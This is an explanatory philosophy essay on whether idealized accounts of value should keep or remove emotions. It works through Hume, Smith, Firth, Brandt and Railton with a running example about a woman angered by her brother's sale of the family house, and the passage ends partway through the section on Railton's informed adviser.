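# Should Idealized Values Keep Emotions or Remove Them?

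## What does it mean to idealize someone's values, and where do emotions come in?

In ethics, to idealize a person's values is to replace their actual attitudes with those they would have under better conditions, such as fuller information, calm or impartiality. Since the eighteenth century, many philosophers have used idealized attitudes to explain what is good for someone or what is morally right. They have agreed much less about whether to keep emotions. Some treat anger, grief and fear as disturbances that better conditions would remove. Others think that caring about anything partly consists in being prone to such feelings. If they are right, an idealized person without these feelings would have no values.

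The debate over emotions is much older than these theories. The emotion entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces one side through Seneca, who wanted people to destroy their anger rather than just control it, and Kant, who thought emotions were foreign to a person's self. David Hume took the other side, writing that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

### Why idealize at all?

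People who lack relevant information can want things that would not benefit them and fail to want things that would. This is a problem for the simplest theory of a person's good, which says that it consists in getting what they want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that the two are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet would love it. *How to be a Subjectivist* (Sobel 2017) uses the example of a glass of petrol that a person reasonably takes for gin and tonic.

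Those are mistakes of fact, but Hume was more concerned with moods and partiality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains, Hume observed that people most readily share the feelings of those close to them, and that their present state of mind affects their judgments. Yet they also approve of the virtues of distant strangers, and even of enemies. Hume thought this was because judgments based on passing appearances keep contradicting one another, so people learn to judge from a common point of view that sets aside their own interests and current mood. They still arrive at a sentiment, and Hume did not think they were aiming at a standard independent of human responses.

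Several kinds of theory build on corrections like these. One of them, *idealizing subjectivism*, holds that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, that person would value it after idealization. The "because" means that the idealized attitude makes the thing valuable. Someone who believes that values are independent of anybody's attitudes could accept the rest of the definition, on the ground that well-informed people notice what is valuable. David Enoch has objected that if attitudes make things valuable, there is no good reason to idealize them.

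The most influential version is the *full-information account*, on which a person's good is what they would want for themselves if fully and vividly informed. Sobel traces it to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. By that test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, setting moral considerations aside, that option is better for them. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later worked out detailed versions.

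An *ideal observer* is usually someone else, an imagined judge with qualities such as full knowledge and impartiality, whose reactions determine what is right. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups ideal observer theories with divine command theories because both characterize moral properties through the responses of certain individuals. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, the best-known modern version, is dispassionate. Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an eighteenth-century forerunner, has feelings. Smith holds that resentment is proper when every impartial spectator would sympathize with it.

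*Sentimentalism* is the family of views on which moral judgments, moral facts or moral knowledge depend on emotions or similar responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four claims that are often held together: that sentiments explain why people make the moral judgments they do, that these judgments are at least partly made up of sentiments or are about them, that moral facts have to do with sentimental responses, and that sentiments provide moral knowledge or justification. The claims are logically independent, so someone might hold that people learn of injustice through indignation but deny that indignation helps make things unjust.

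### Emotions and their neighbours

In ordinary speech, "emotion" covers several different things. Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni, in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, give the example "Sam is angry with his father". This may mean that Sam is feeling an episode of anger, which begins, swells and fades. Or it may mean that he tends to get angry with his father, which is true even when he is asleep. Most philosophers use "emotion" only for the episode and call the lasting tendency an *emotional disposition*. Love for a person involves a disposition to feel many different emotions, including joy at a visit, fear during an illness and grief at a death.

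An emotion also has an object, which it evaluates. Someone who fears a dog, for example, takes it to be dangerous. The emotion is *fitting* if the object really has the feature in question. Moods seem to lack this kind of object. A grumpy person need not be grumpy about anything, though some philosophers reply that grumpiness is irritation at the world at large. Desires also differ from emotions, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the difference by "direction of fit". Satisfying a desire that doesn't match the world means changing the world, whereas a fear that doesn't match the world, such as fear of a harmless dog, ought to go. Philosophers who identify emotions with urges to act have trouble with this contrast, and some of them conclude that emotions have both directions of fit.

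Psychologists also distinguish feelings by where they come from. Suppose someone is choosing between two investments. In the terms used by Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) in *Emotion and Decision Making*, fear of losing the money is *integral* to the choice, while fear about a speech due that afternoon is *incidental*. They count the integral fear as a defensible input and the incidental one as irrelevant. Incidental feelings still affect judgments, though. In a 1983 experiment they describe, Johnson and Tversky gave people newspaper stories that improved or worsened their mood, then asked them to estimate how many people die of various causes. Those who read the gloomy stories gave higher estimates, even for causes of death unrelated to the story.

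Integral emotions can mislead people, just as incidental ones can. Fear of flying, for example, is integral to the decision whether to fly, but it leads some people to drive instead, at a much higher risk of death over the same distance.

### Ana and her brother

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has argued that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. Suppose Ana learns, a month after her mother's funeral, that her brother sold their mother's house without telling her. She grew up in that house. She assumes he wanted the money, she is furious, and she wants never to speak to him again. There are at least three quite different ways to idealize Ana's values.

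One can **correct** the belief behind Ana's anger. Her brother sold the house during their mother's last year, and the money paid for her care. Once Ana knows this, she may stop being angry, or she may still be angry that he kept the sale from her. Her anger might even outlast the belief, just as people can still fear flying after seeing the safety statistics. Correction can change her anger only by changing what she believes. It leaves her free to feel whatever the facts prompt, which may be gratitude or fresh grief.

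One can **discount** the state in which Ana judges by asking her again when she is calm, or by giving less weight to what she wants tonight. In a modest version of this, 21 US states made couples wait between one and six days after getting a marriage licence, by Lerner and colleagues' count. Discounting doesn't change Ana's beliefs or attachments. If she still thinks her brother sold the house out of greed, she may calmly want to cut him off.

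One can instead **delete** the disposition behind the anger by imagining Ana with no attachment to the house or to her brother. This removes her fury and her wish never to speak to him again, but it also removes her reason to make peace. She may keep some practical reasons to be civil, but she would lose nothing she cared about if they never spoke again.

Someone who means only to discount emotions can easily end up deleting them, because "imagine her calm" describes both. A person can be calm because an hour has passed or because nothing is at stake for her.

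Sobel justifies idealization on the ground that it gives authority to desires formed with an accurate understanding of what an option would really be like, and compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and make sure that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the first taste. On this rationale, correction needs no further defence. Discounting anger has a good defence whenever the anger distorts understanding as toothpaste distorts taste, for example if Ana is too enraged to picture what ten years without her brother would be like. Whether anger has this effect must be settled case by case. The rationale does not support deletion at all, because removing an emotion is like numbing the tongue before the taste test.

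A defender of deletion could answer that love is more like a standing bias towards one flavour than like a tongue. This answer has some force if the question is what is right between Ana, her brother and everyone else the sale affected, which is the sort of question people put to an ideal observer. It is then reasonable to remove partiality. The answer looks much weaker if the question is what is good for Ana. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Railton wrote that a person's good must be able to engage that person, at least if they were rational and aware, and that to suppose otherwise would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If we work out Ana's good from what she would want if she loved nobody, we risk adopting such a conception.

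Sobel requires a subjectivist's idealization to be procedural, meaning that it must not assume that some things are worthier of desire than others. Deleting Ana's love of the house because it is only a house breaks this rule, while deleting all her emotional dispositions does not. But Sobel points out that a rule privileging whatever a person desires on Tuesdays or while wearing a hat would also be procedural. A procedure must also bring out the person's genuine concerns, and someone who wants to delete all emotion would need to show that doing so achieves this.

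### Four roles an emotion can have

What to do with Ana's emotions depends on what role they play in her values, and they can play more than one.

An emotion can be a source of error. Anger may lead Ana to assume the worst of her brother, or it may be left over from a humiliating day at work.

An emotion can be *evidence of value*. She may learn from her fury that having a say in what happens to the family's things matters to her. Svavarsdóttir (2020) takes something like this to be the standard way of identifying what has basic value. One first gets clear on what an object is like, then sees whether one responds to it emotionally and motivationally. The method thus combines correction with feeling. An emotion in this role is in principle replaceable, as a thermometer is, if there is another way to learn the same thing.

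A stronger claim is that emotion is a *constituent of valuing*. *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?*, an essay from Big Questions Online, says that to care about something is to be emotionally affected by what happens to it, afraid when it is under threat, relieved when the threat passes, and angry or disappointed when it comes to harm. If that is right, being vulnerable to hurt by her brother is part of what it is for Ana to care about him. Svavarsdóttir has a slightly different account, in which valuing is an attitude that *grounds* stable emotional and motivational dispositions. This leaves open that the attitude underlies those dispositions rather than consisting of them. Even so, it is hard to see what would be left of Ana's love if every feeling it could give rise to were removed. Wallin, in *Affective Engagement*, goes further and treats emotions as ways of expressing one's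 cares and commitments, so that whether an emotion is fitting depends on everything the person cares about. On that view, nobody could assess Ana's anger from the facts of the sale alone.

Finally, an emotion can be *part of what is valued*. Ana may want to be a daughter who grieves for her mother, and might think less of herself if she got over the loss in a week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea from the Earl of Shaftesbury, who noticed around 1700 that people who reflect on their own pity, kindness or gratitude come to like or dislike those feelings.

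Applied to these roles, the three operations have quite different results.

| Role of the emotion | Correct the belief | Discount the state | Delete the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Removes errors that rest on false beliefs | Removes errors due to rage or to an unrelated bad day | Removes the error and the attachment together |
| Evidence of value | Improves the evidence | May lose a signal that only the anger gave | Destroys the instrument |
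| Constituent of valuing | Keeps the valuing, now with a true picture of its object | Keeps the valuing, since only the episode passes | Ends the valuing |
| Part of what is valued | Shows Ana what a life with grief would be like | Keeps the wish to grieve, if she still has it when calm | Depends on whether the wish to grieve can survive without love |

This is why "are emotions a bias, or are they constitutive of value?" is a poor question to ask about Ana's case as a whole. Her fury misleads her about her brother's motive, but it is also good evidence that he left her out, and it comes from a love that may be part of valuing him. Proving that her fury misled her about the money would not settle whether that love is part of valuing him. Someone who thinks emotions are constitutive of value can also accept asking Ana again next month, because she will still love her brother when she is calm.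 They object to deleting her emotions, and evidence that people judge badly in a rage doesn't support deleting them.

An opponent may propose deleting only Ana's disposition to anger and keeping her love. Whether this is possible depends on how separable the emotions in a disposition are. If caring about someone consists in being disposed to feel the whole range of emotions, including anger, then removing the anger removes some of the caring. But people sometimes feel sadness and no anger when someone they love wrongs them, and it seems odd to say that they care less. The constitutive claim is more plausible for a person's emotional dispositions taken together than for any single emotion.

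The wish to grieve raises a separate problem, because one might remove an emotion either from the mind that judges a life or from the life itself. An adviser who feels no grief could in principle still recommend that Ana grieve, if the adviser wants for her what she most deeply wants. An idealized Ana without attachments is less likely to recommend it, since she has no reason of her own to care whether anyone mourns her mother.

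## Which emotions do ideal observer theories exclude?

Few philosophers have wanted a moral judge with no emotions at all. The ancient Stoics came closest. They held that a passion such as fear or grief contains the false belief that something other than one's own virtue or vice is truly good or bad. Their sage, a perfectly wise person, never accepts such beliefs and so has no passions, but still has "good feelings". Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of philosophers, lists three: joy in place of pleasure, caution in place of fear, and rational wishing in place of craving. Grief has no counterpart on the list because, for the Stoics, the only real evil is vice, and the sage has none.

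A Stoic would therefore regard Ana's grief for her mother as a mistake and want her to stop grieving. But it is a mistake only if the Stoics are right that a mother's death is not truly bad. The Stoic list of permitted feelings thus depends on a prior theory of what is good. Ideal observer theorists cannot assume such a theory, because the observer's reactions are supposed to determine what is right.

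### Hume's general point of view

David Hume and Adam Smith began with feelings and asked how to make them suitable for moral judgment. Harman's *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator* (1986) explains that they and their predecessor Francis Hutcheson explored the idea that right and wrong depend on the reactions of impartial spectators, much as colours depend on how things look to people. On such a theory, morality would have no basis if the spectators had no feelings.

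Hume's account of moral judgment starts with sympathy, by which he meant coming to share another person's feeling. This is closer to what we now call empathy. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, reconstructs how sympathy leads to judgment. A trait such as generosity benefits or pleases the person who has it, or the people around them. A spectator who sympathizes with any of these people feels some of their pleasure, which leads the spectator to approve of the trait. Disapproval arises from shared pain in the same way.

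Hume saw two difficulties with explaining moral esteem by sympathy. The first is that we sympathize more with people close to us, but we don't esteem a good character more because the person is close to us. The second is what he called "virtue in rags". We still think well of a generous man locked in a dungeon, even though he helps nobody and so there is no actual benefit to sympathize with.

His solution to both was the common, or general, point of view. The spectator takes it up by sympathizing with the people who regularly deal with the person being judged. For virtue in rags, the spectator relies on general rules about what a trait usually does, and imagines the good the man's character would normally have done. A stranger judging whether Ana's brother is considerate would have to sympathize with his mother, his colleagues and Ana. Ana would have to do the same, and her fury would then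 count as one person's response to him among several.

This procedure removes only the part of a feeling that comes from the spectator's particular position, so it does not ban any kind of emotion. The remaining feeling is weaker. Hume admitted that other people's interests and pleasures "touch us more faintly than our own", but he thought they made up for this by being more constant and more widely shared.

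Hume wanted a shared standpoint, the general point of view, so that people could "converse together on any reasonable terms", but it may not produce agreement. A man may show different sides of himself to his family and to his colleagues, and the people around him may be biased. Some spectators are also closer to those people than others are, so sympathy is still uneven.

Ben-Moshe proposes to repair the account with a second stage, modelled partly on Hume's essay on taste. After sympathizing with some of the people affected, spectators compare what they have learned and reason about it together. An aunt may know how Ana's brother behaved during their mother's illness, and a colleague may know whether he is secretive with everyone. Such discussion can bring them closer to full and unbiased knowledge of how he affects others. It is less clear what discussion can do when two people know the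 same facts but one cares less. Hume's later work appeals to a "humanity" common to all people, but Ben-Moshe points out that people vary widely in benevolence.

### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith argued that a spectator sympathizes by imagining changing places with someone and feeling a weaker version of the emotion that situation would provoke. The spectator's emotion need not match the other person's. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Smith's example of a mother who hears her sick baby moaning. Her sorrow includes the baby's helplessness as she imagines it, but also her own terror about what the illness may lead to, which the baby cannot feel.

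The spectator judges by comparing their sympathetic feeling with the original one. They approve of the original as suited to its object when the two are in "perfect concord" and disapprove when they don't match. Since sympathetic feelings are usually fainter, a person who wants others to share their anger has to lower it to a level others can reach. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, repeatedly seeing our conduct through other people's eyes also makes us more impartial, since our passions are less forceful when others reflect them back.

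Suppose Ana tells a friend the whole story, including where the money went. The friend can probably share her resentment at having been left out, but may not be able to share her wish never to speak to her brother again. By Smith's test, Ana's resentment is proper up to the level the friend can share, and she ought to let go of the rest. This is the discounting described in the previous section, except that Smith offers a way to work out how much to discount.

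He also thought people could feel too little. He believed that someone who mourned no more for their own father than for a stranger's would meet with strong disapproval, and he mocked "stoical apathy" about the misfortunes of one's family. His spectator, who has no personal connection with Ana's mother, would still expect Ana to grieve.

Real bystanders are often misinformed or have something to gain. Smith observed that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that this leads them to imagine a better judge, who is well informed and has no particular tie to anyone involved. But this imagined judge can still have feelings that a whole community shares. In a society of slaveholders, a slaveholder's contempt for enslaved people would be shared by everyone whose opinion he thought to consider.

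Smith's text is ambiguous about whether each society has its own impartial spectator. He allowed that standards of politeness in Russia and France could properly differ, yet he also called the spectator "the representative of mankind". Ben-Moshe again suggests two stages. A spectator formed within a society corrects errors of fact and restrains self-interest, but may still carry the society's prejudices. A universal spectator takes account of everyone whom an action affects, with no restriction on who counts as a person, and so has to enter into the situation of the enslaved. If this works, the contempt disappears because the spectator sympathizes with more people, without a rule forbidding it.

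### Firth's dispassionate observer

*Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (Firth, 1951) calls the ideal observer "dispassionate", a word that suggests a cold figure. Firth introduced this observer to explain what moral statements mean. On his account, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it "in such and such a way" under certain conditions. No such observer has to exist. The analysis is *absolutist*, meaning that a moral statement does not change its meaning with the speaker. It also has to describe the observer without using moral words, since defining "right" as what a good judge approves of would be circular.

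Firth based the observer's qualities on how people already disqualify moral judges, including themselves. We distrust a verdict from someone who did not know the facts, so the observer knows all the non-moral facts. Firth required all of them, rather than only the *relevant* ones, because deciding which facts are relevant seems to require a moral judgment. Richard Brandt later proposed a way to define relevance without this circularity.

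We also disqualify people who know the facts but can't picture them. Firth noted that moralists have blamed many crimes on a lack of imagination, and that we may fail to treat strangers like brothers because we imagine their joys and sorrows less vividly. His observer is therefore *omnipercipient*, able to imagine everything with complete vividness. This power of imagination corrects the same bias towards what is near that troubled Hume, and Firth does not list sympathy as a separate requirement.

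The ideal observer is disinterested, for the same reason that a judge with a stake in the outcome should step down. The observer is also consistent, because we lose confidence in someone whose reactions to the same act conflict. Otherwise the observer is a normal human being, which is in some tension with Firth's remark that any plausible description of an ideal observer would partly describe God.

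Dispassion is needed because a judge with nothing to gain may still hate the defendant. Firth used the word narrowly, to exclude jealousy, self-love, personal hatred and other emotions directed towards particular individuals as such. The observer would not feel Ana's anger at her brother, because it depends on his being *her* brother and on *her* having grown up in the house. Indignation at anyone who hides such a sale from a sister could stay, since it is directed at a kind of conduct and would be the same if strangers were involved.

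Firth's treatment of love and compassion fits this narrow reading. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Firth denied that it would be a "logical mistake" to attribute them to the observer, as it would be if a dispassionate observer could have no emotions. He left them out because he did not think they necessarily make someone a better judge. He argued that they are valuable to a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to come with them, and the observer already has both. Firth was treating compassion as evidence of value, and therefore as replaceable.

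The definition also does not specify what the observer's morally significant reaction consists of. It might be a feeling of approval or something less emotional, such as an experience of the act as required. Dispassion limits only what may influence the reaction. In a list that Kawall (2006) reproduces in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Brandt credits Firth's theory with explaining why our feelings, "and especially our sympathies", are properly engaged when we think about ethics.

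### When ideal observers disagree

If the reaction is a feeling, it can come only from the ways in which Firth's observer is "otherwise normal." Brandt objected in 1955 that normal people differ in emotional make-up. Two observers might know and imagine everything, have no personal ties to anyone involved, and still react differently because they were brought up to feel differently.

An observer who grew up among people for whom family property is everyone's business might be appalled by the brother's secrecy, while one who grew up where a son was expected to spare his sisters such worries might find it considerate. Neither has made a mistake of fact or ever met Ana. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, raises the general worry that our emotional nature is contingent and perhaps not even common to all humans, so a theory that rests moral truth on it risks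 becoming relativist.

Brandt was willing to accept some relativism. In a version he gave in his work on Hopi ethics, calling an act wrong amounts to saying that *I* would feel obligated not to do it if I were normal, impartial and fully informed. If someone with different emotional dispositions says the same words, they make a claim about themselves, and both claims can be true. (He later moved to a theory of what a person would rationally desire after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.)

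Firth's definition gives a different result because it counts an act as right only if any ideal observer would react to it in the required way. If the two observers really do disagree about the brother's secrecy, it is false that the secrecy was right and also false that it was wrong. This keeps the theory absolutist, but the more often observers would disagree, the more acts would be neither right nor wrong. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, concludes that if all ideal observers would agree about only some moral questions, the truth lies somewhere between objectivism and extreme relativism. An absolutist can also doubt that observers with full information and a perfect imagination would disagree often. The second observer might stop admiring the brother's silence after vividly imagining how Ana learned of the sale. But this is a prediction about human psychology, and the definition doesn't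 guarantee it.

Richard Henson raised a more basic problem in 1956. He saw no reason to suppose that an observer with Firth's qualities would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. Campbell argues that appealing to what normal people approve of is a poor foundation, because if a catastrophe killed everyone except sadists and psychopaths, they would become the norm. Fixing the standard to what is statistically normal among actual people today avoids this, but the choice then looks arbitrary, since human beings might have had other dispositions. The philosopher David Lewis, who accepted a theory of this type anyway, admitted he was disturbed that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze".

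Campbell's own solution is to drop "otherwise normal" and make the observer benevolent, with an impartial concern for the welfare of all conscious creatures for its own sake. He considers treating benevolence as a mere desire, which would be simpler, but leans towards treating it as care. He quotes Stephen Darwall, who holds that someone who cares about a person is disposed to feel sad on their behalf when they suffer, and that a frustrated desire for their welfare would not explain the sadness. On this version of the theory, the observer must have an emotional disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality gives a reason to define the observer partly by what it has, since defining an impartial agent only by the preferences and emotions it lacks risks describing an indifferent one.

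### Should the judge have passions?

Jonathan Harrison, who wrote a sympathetic commentary on Firth in 1956, suggested that the theory should be about ideal *reactions* instead of ideal observers. This small change has some appeal because we could then require that a particular reaction not come from hatred, without having to imagine a being incapable of hatred. In Ana's case, we could discount her anger without removing the disposition behind it.

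Campbell and Rankin give conflicting accounts of Harrison's view of dispassion. Campbell reports that Harrison disagreed with Firth about it and preferred Smith's spectator, in whom sympathy stirs up passion. In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Rankin (2010) takes Harrison's theory to require that whoever has the ideal reaction be dispassionate. She argues that they should be passionate, because passion provides motivation to act and a passionate judge keeps ethical decisions within human reach.

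Kawall's defence of ideal observers somewhat weakens the second reason. A theory of what makes acts right need not require anyone to become an ideal observer, or even to imagine being one. We can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation, and we may likewise be able to predict an observer's approval without sharing its powers. But we can check predictions about bats by watching them, which we can't do with an ideal observer. Kawall answers that a well-informed person of good character will usually react as the observer would. That is believable if the observer's emotional make-up is much like ours, but much less so if it isn't, so Rankin seems to be right that emotional distance would reduce our knowledge.

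Her point about motivation is harder to assess, because a judge's passion does not automatically move the person judged. An observer might be furious with Ana's brother, and he might not care. Ben-Moshe also complains that Firth's observer is too far removed from human sensibilities, but he looks for the motive in ordinary people. On his modest version of the theory, they build the impartial spectator from their own experience of judging and being judged, because they want to be worthy of approval. Ana may listen to such a spectator because she already wants her anger to be the kind a fair-minded person could respect.

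Rankin and Firth may also disagree less than their adjectives suggest. An observer who feels strong sympathy for everyone an act affects is passionate in the everyday sense, but could still be dispassionate in Firth's sense if none of that sympathy is for particular people as such.

### Can the list be justified without assuming the verdicts?

By 1971 Harrison had become more sceptical. He asked why an ideal observer should be dispassionate and consistent at all. If the reason is that we morally approve of these qualities, we are using moral judgments to design the observer who is supposed to settle moral questions. He compared this to "rigging the election", since we could keep redefining the observer until it approved of what we already approve of. Enoch similarly objects that delivering the right answers is not enough to justify idealization.

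A fair test is whether we can justify excluding an emotion before we know which verdict it would lead to. Excluding personal hatred passes this test. A court removes a judge who hates the defendant without first working out whether the judge would decide wrongly, because the judge would react differently if somebody else had done the same thing. Jealousy and self-love fail as guides for the same reason. Hume's rationale assumes even less, only that people who all speak from their own position cannot reach a common judgment.

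Making the observer impartial does not have to bias the result against family loyalty, though someone who gives loyalty great weight might object that it does. Kawall, following Cynthia Stark, notes that an impartial observer could approve of a person who favours her loved ones. For example, Firth's observer has no special love for Ana's mother but can still think it right for Ana to have it.

These rationales assume that morality concerns what people can judge in common. Campbell argues that this assumption is harmless because any moral theory has to begin with some idea of its subject. Everyone would reject, for example, an observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia. A theory can use our beliefs about its subject as a guide without claiming that the moral facts were fixed before anybody responded to anything, a claim that would ruin an ideal observer theory.

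Cruelty is much harder to exclude. Suppose an observer enjoys anyone's suffering. Firth's dispassion does not rule out this pleasure, because it is not directed towards any particular individual as such. The observer has nothing at stake, can be consistent, and will enjoy the suffering more by imagining it vividly. A general disgust at some harmless practice would also meet these conditions. To exclude such feelings, Firth has to rely on the observer being otherwise normal, which works only as long as most people are not cruel. Campbell can rely on benevolence, which always works, but he chooses it because he thinks welfare is what matters morally. He says so openly and replies that he aims to revise our concept of moral value, so he may judge the revised concept by how well it serves its purpose. That reply is reasonable for a reformer, but it would not have helped Firth, who wanted to say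 what moral statements mean. And because Campbell chooses benevolence on moral grounds, nobody can cite the benevolent observer's reactions as independent evidence that cruelty is wrong.

Smith's spectator has the same problem, even though he need not be benevolent to begin with. He comes to dislike cruelty by imagining himself as its victim. But he can also imagine himself as the torturer, and if he found that he enjoyed it, he would sympathize with the torturer's pleasure. Smith relies on the spectator to recoil when he imagines being the torturer. Most people would recoil because of the emotions they have, but impartiality and information alone do not ensure that reaction.

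## What happens to emotions when a person is fully informed?

Ideal observer theories have to give their observer some emotional make-up, and it is hard to justify one without moral assumptions. Full-information accounts of a person's good seem to avoid this problem, because the judge is the person whose good is being judged. Ana's good, for example, depends on what Ana would want if she knew more. She already loves her mother, so nobody has to decide whether the judge should. But information changes what people feel, and people may be unable to take in some information without feeling something. Giving a person full information therefore affects their emotions, even if the account never mentions emotions.

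### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt gave the most detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what a person would rationally desire, and to explain "rationally" without using value words. His test applies to intrinsic desires and aversions, those a person has towards something for its own sake. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt drew on psychotherapy. Many therapies change people's behaviour partly by confronting them with facts about what they want, and Brandt inferred that these facts change their desires.

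He called his own procedure *cognitive psychotherapy*. In it, a person confronts a desire with relevant available information by "repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational otherwise.

Brandt also excluded several ways of influencing the person that real therapists use: prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. He thought any of these could bring in somebody's values along with the facts. So nobody may artificially calm the person down, although calm is what many people first think of when they imagine better conditions for judging.

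Brandt argued that facts can change desires because of how people acquire them. A child comes to associate one thing with another, and the resulting liking or aversion spreads to whatever seems similar. Repeated attention to the differences can undo this. He described four kinds of mistaken desire. Some depend on false beliefs. Some are artificial products of upbringing, as when parents teach a child to look down on a trade the family knows nothing about. Others generalize from atypical examples, and still others are exaggerated because of early deprivation, like a craving for money in someone who grew up hungry.

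A fear of dogs that comes from a single bite generalizes from an untypical example. Suppose a farm dog bites a five-year-old boy who reaches into its bowl. Thirty years later he still crosses the road to avoid dogs and turns down invitations from a friend who owns a spaniel. In cognitive psychotherapy he would picture in detail how the bite came about, how the spaniel behaves with small children, and what evenings at his friend's house are like. He would do this many times, including at moments when it matters, such as when he is about to refuse an invitation. If Brandt is right about how people learn, the thought of a dog should gradually frighten him less. The fear might disappear or shrink to a fear of dogs that growl. Brandt would count the smaller fear as rational because it survived the therapy.

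The man's fear might also not change at all. Brandt acknowledged that people learn some aversions so firmly at an early age that nothing removes them, and wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." The man's fear would then count as rational because facts cannot remove it. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. By the same reasoning, it is rational for an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends to want to drink, if he still wants to when fully aware of these losses. Sennett suggests a third category of *non-rational* desires, which facts neither weaken nor strengthen. That seems a sensible category for the man's fear, but Brandt then couldn't say whether the emotional reactions that people find hardest to change are rational or irrational.

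Brandt writes about desires and aversions, but his procedure also affects emotions. In *Two Conceptions of the Self*, Piper reads him as treating a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of something and disappointment at not getting it. If that is what a desire is, extinguishing one removes a disposition to feel those emotions.

Cognitive psychotherapy therefore goes further than the correction described earlier for Ana, which could change her anger only by changing her beliefs. The man who is afraid of dogs may have known for years that the spaniel is harmless, and so have no false belief to correct. The procedure uses only truths, but repeating them can remove his disposition to feel afraid.

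### Healthy desires and rational ones

In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper objects to this reliance on repetition, arguing that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation and really distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. For example, people whose parents punished them for playing might dislike relaxation and humour as adults. Cognitive psychotherapy might cure them by weakening the link between play and punishment, and they would be happier for it, but they would not have reasoned their way to a new view of play.

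As Piper points out, Brandt counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire, so he cannot say which facts a person ought to take into account. If someone wants to drink himself into oblivion, and reading about liver disease does nothing to this desire, then the medical facts are irrelevant to whether his desire is rational. We could not even criticize the drinker for failing to take them seriously. Brandt could reply that he allows only facts and logic to influence desires, and that it is unclear what else rationality could require of them, but this still does not tell us which facts a person ought to consider.

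The test also threatens desires that nobody wants to lose. People acquire most of their likings by association, and might lose many of them by dwelling on how they acquired them. Brandt recognized this danger and gave examples such as a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore specified that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders *would actually* diminish it, not just that they conceivably could.

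Piper rejects the distinction between what would happen and what could happen, since both are equally hypothetical. That seems too hasty. If someone dropped a wine glass and a steel cup, both could conceivably break, but only the glass would. Brandt can draw the same distinction for desires.

Still, Brandt has to judge Ana's love for her mother without considering what her mother was like. The love probably began with food and warmth. He has to call it irrational if dwelling on this origin would cool it, and rational otherwise.

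### Facts that put people off

The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that vivid attention can destroy desires that nobody thinks mistaken. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) gives two examples. Someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose the desire after repeatedly picturing where tripe comes from. Someone else might no longer want to spend their life with a person after learning every thought that person has ever had. The first change would come from squeamishness and the second perhaps from insecurity, but neither example gives the person a reason to change their plans.

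Here the facts have triggered an emotion, and the emotion has removed the desire. Brandt's defender might answer that the emotion has to go through the procedure too. Disgust at tripe may generalize from an early association with filth, and people get used to such things, as medical students get used to dissection. If the person also pictures how tripe tastes and how harmless it is, the disgust could fade before the appetite does. I think this is the best reply to the tripe example, but it makes the outcome depend on which of two conditioned reactions is more persistent, and there is no reason to expect the more persistent reaction to be the better guide.

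Hubin concludes that the important question is whether a desire *should* disappear in light of the facts, and that Brandt asks only whether it *would*. Vivid awareness of the facts might cause a chemical change in the brain that ended all desire, but this would reveal nothing about the person's original desires.

Full-information accounts that appeal to how people should react to the facts seem to need a standard for those reactions, which Brandt hoped to avoid. Hubin sees an easy standard only for desires that serve other desires. For example, an investor who wants to make money should stop wanting shares that are about to crash. Hubin thinks there is no such standard for desires that don't serve other desires, and that these give people reasons to act whether or not people would still have them after learning the facts.

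David Velleman raised a different difficulty in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). A person always represents facts in some particular way, and different representations of the same facts can lead to different desires. Ana could think about the sale of the house by studying her mother's care bills, or by picturing the pencil marks on the kitchen door frame that recorded her height every birthday. Both representations are accurate and can be fully vivid, but the bills will tend to soften her anger and the door frame will tend to harden it.

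Requiring Ana to use both representations does not fully solve the problem, because the order may matter, and no fact about the sale determines how long she should spend on each. A more modest theory could count a desire as settled only if it is the same under every accurate representation. That theory would still give verdicts on some desires, but probably not on Ana's wish never to speak to her brother again.

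### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton changed the question that the informed person answers. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that compares these theories with a later proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, gives an example that shows why. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self has no desire to do so because it already knows. Copying the informed self's desires would therefore give bad advice.

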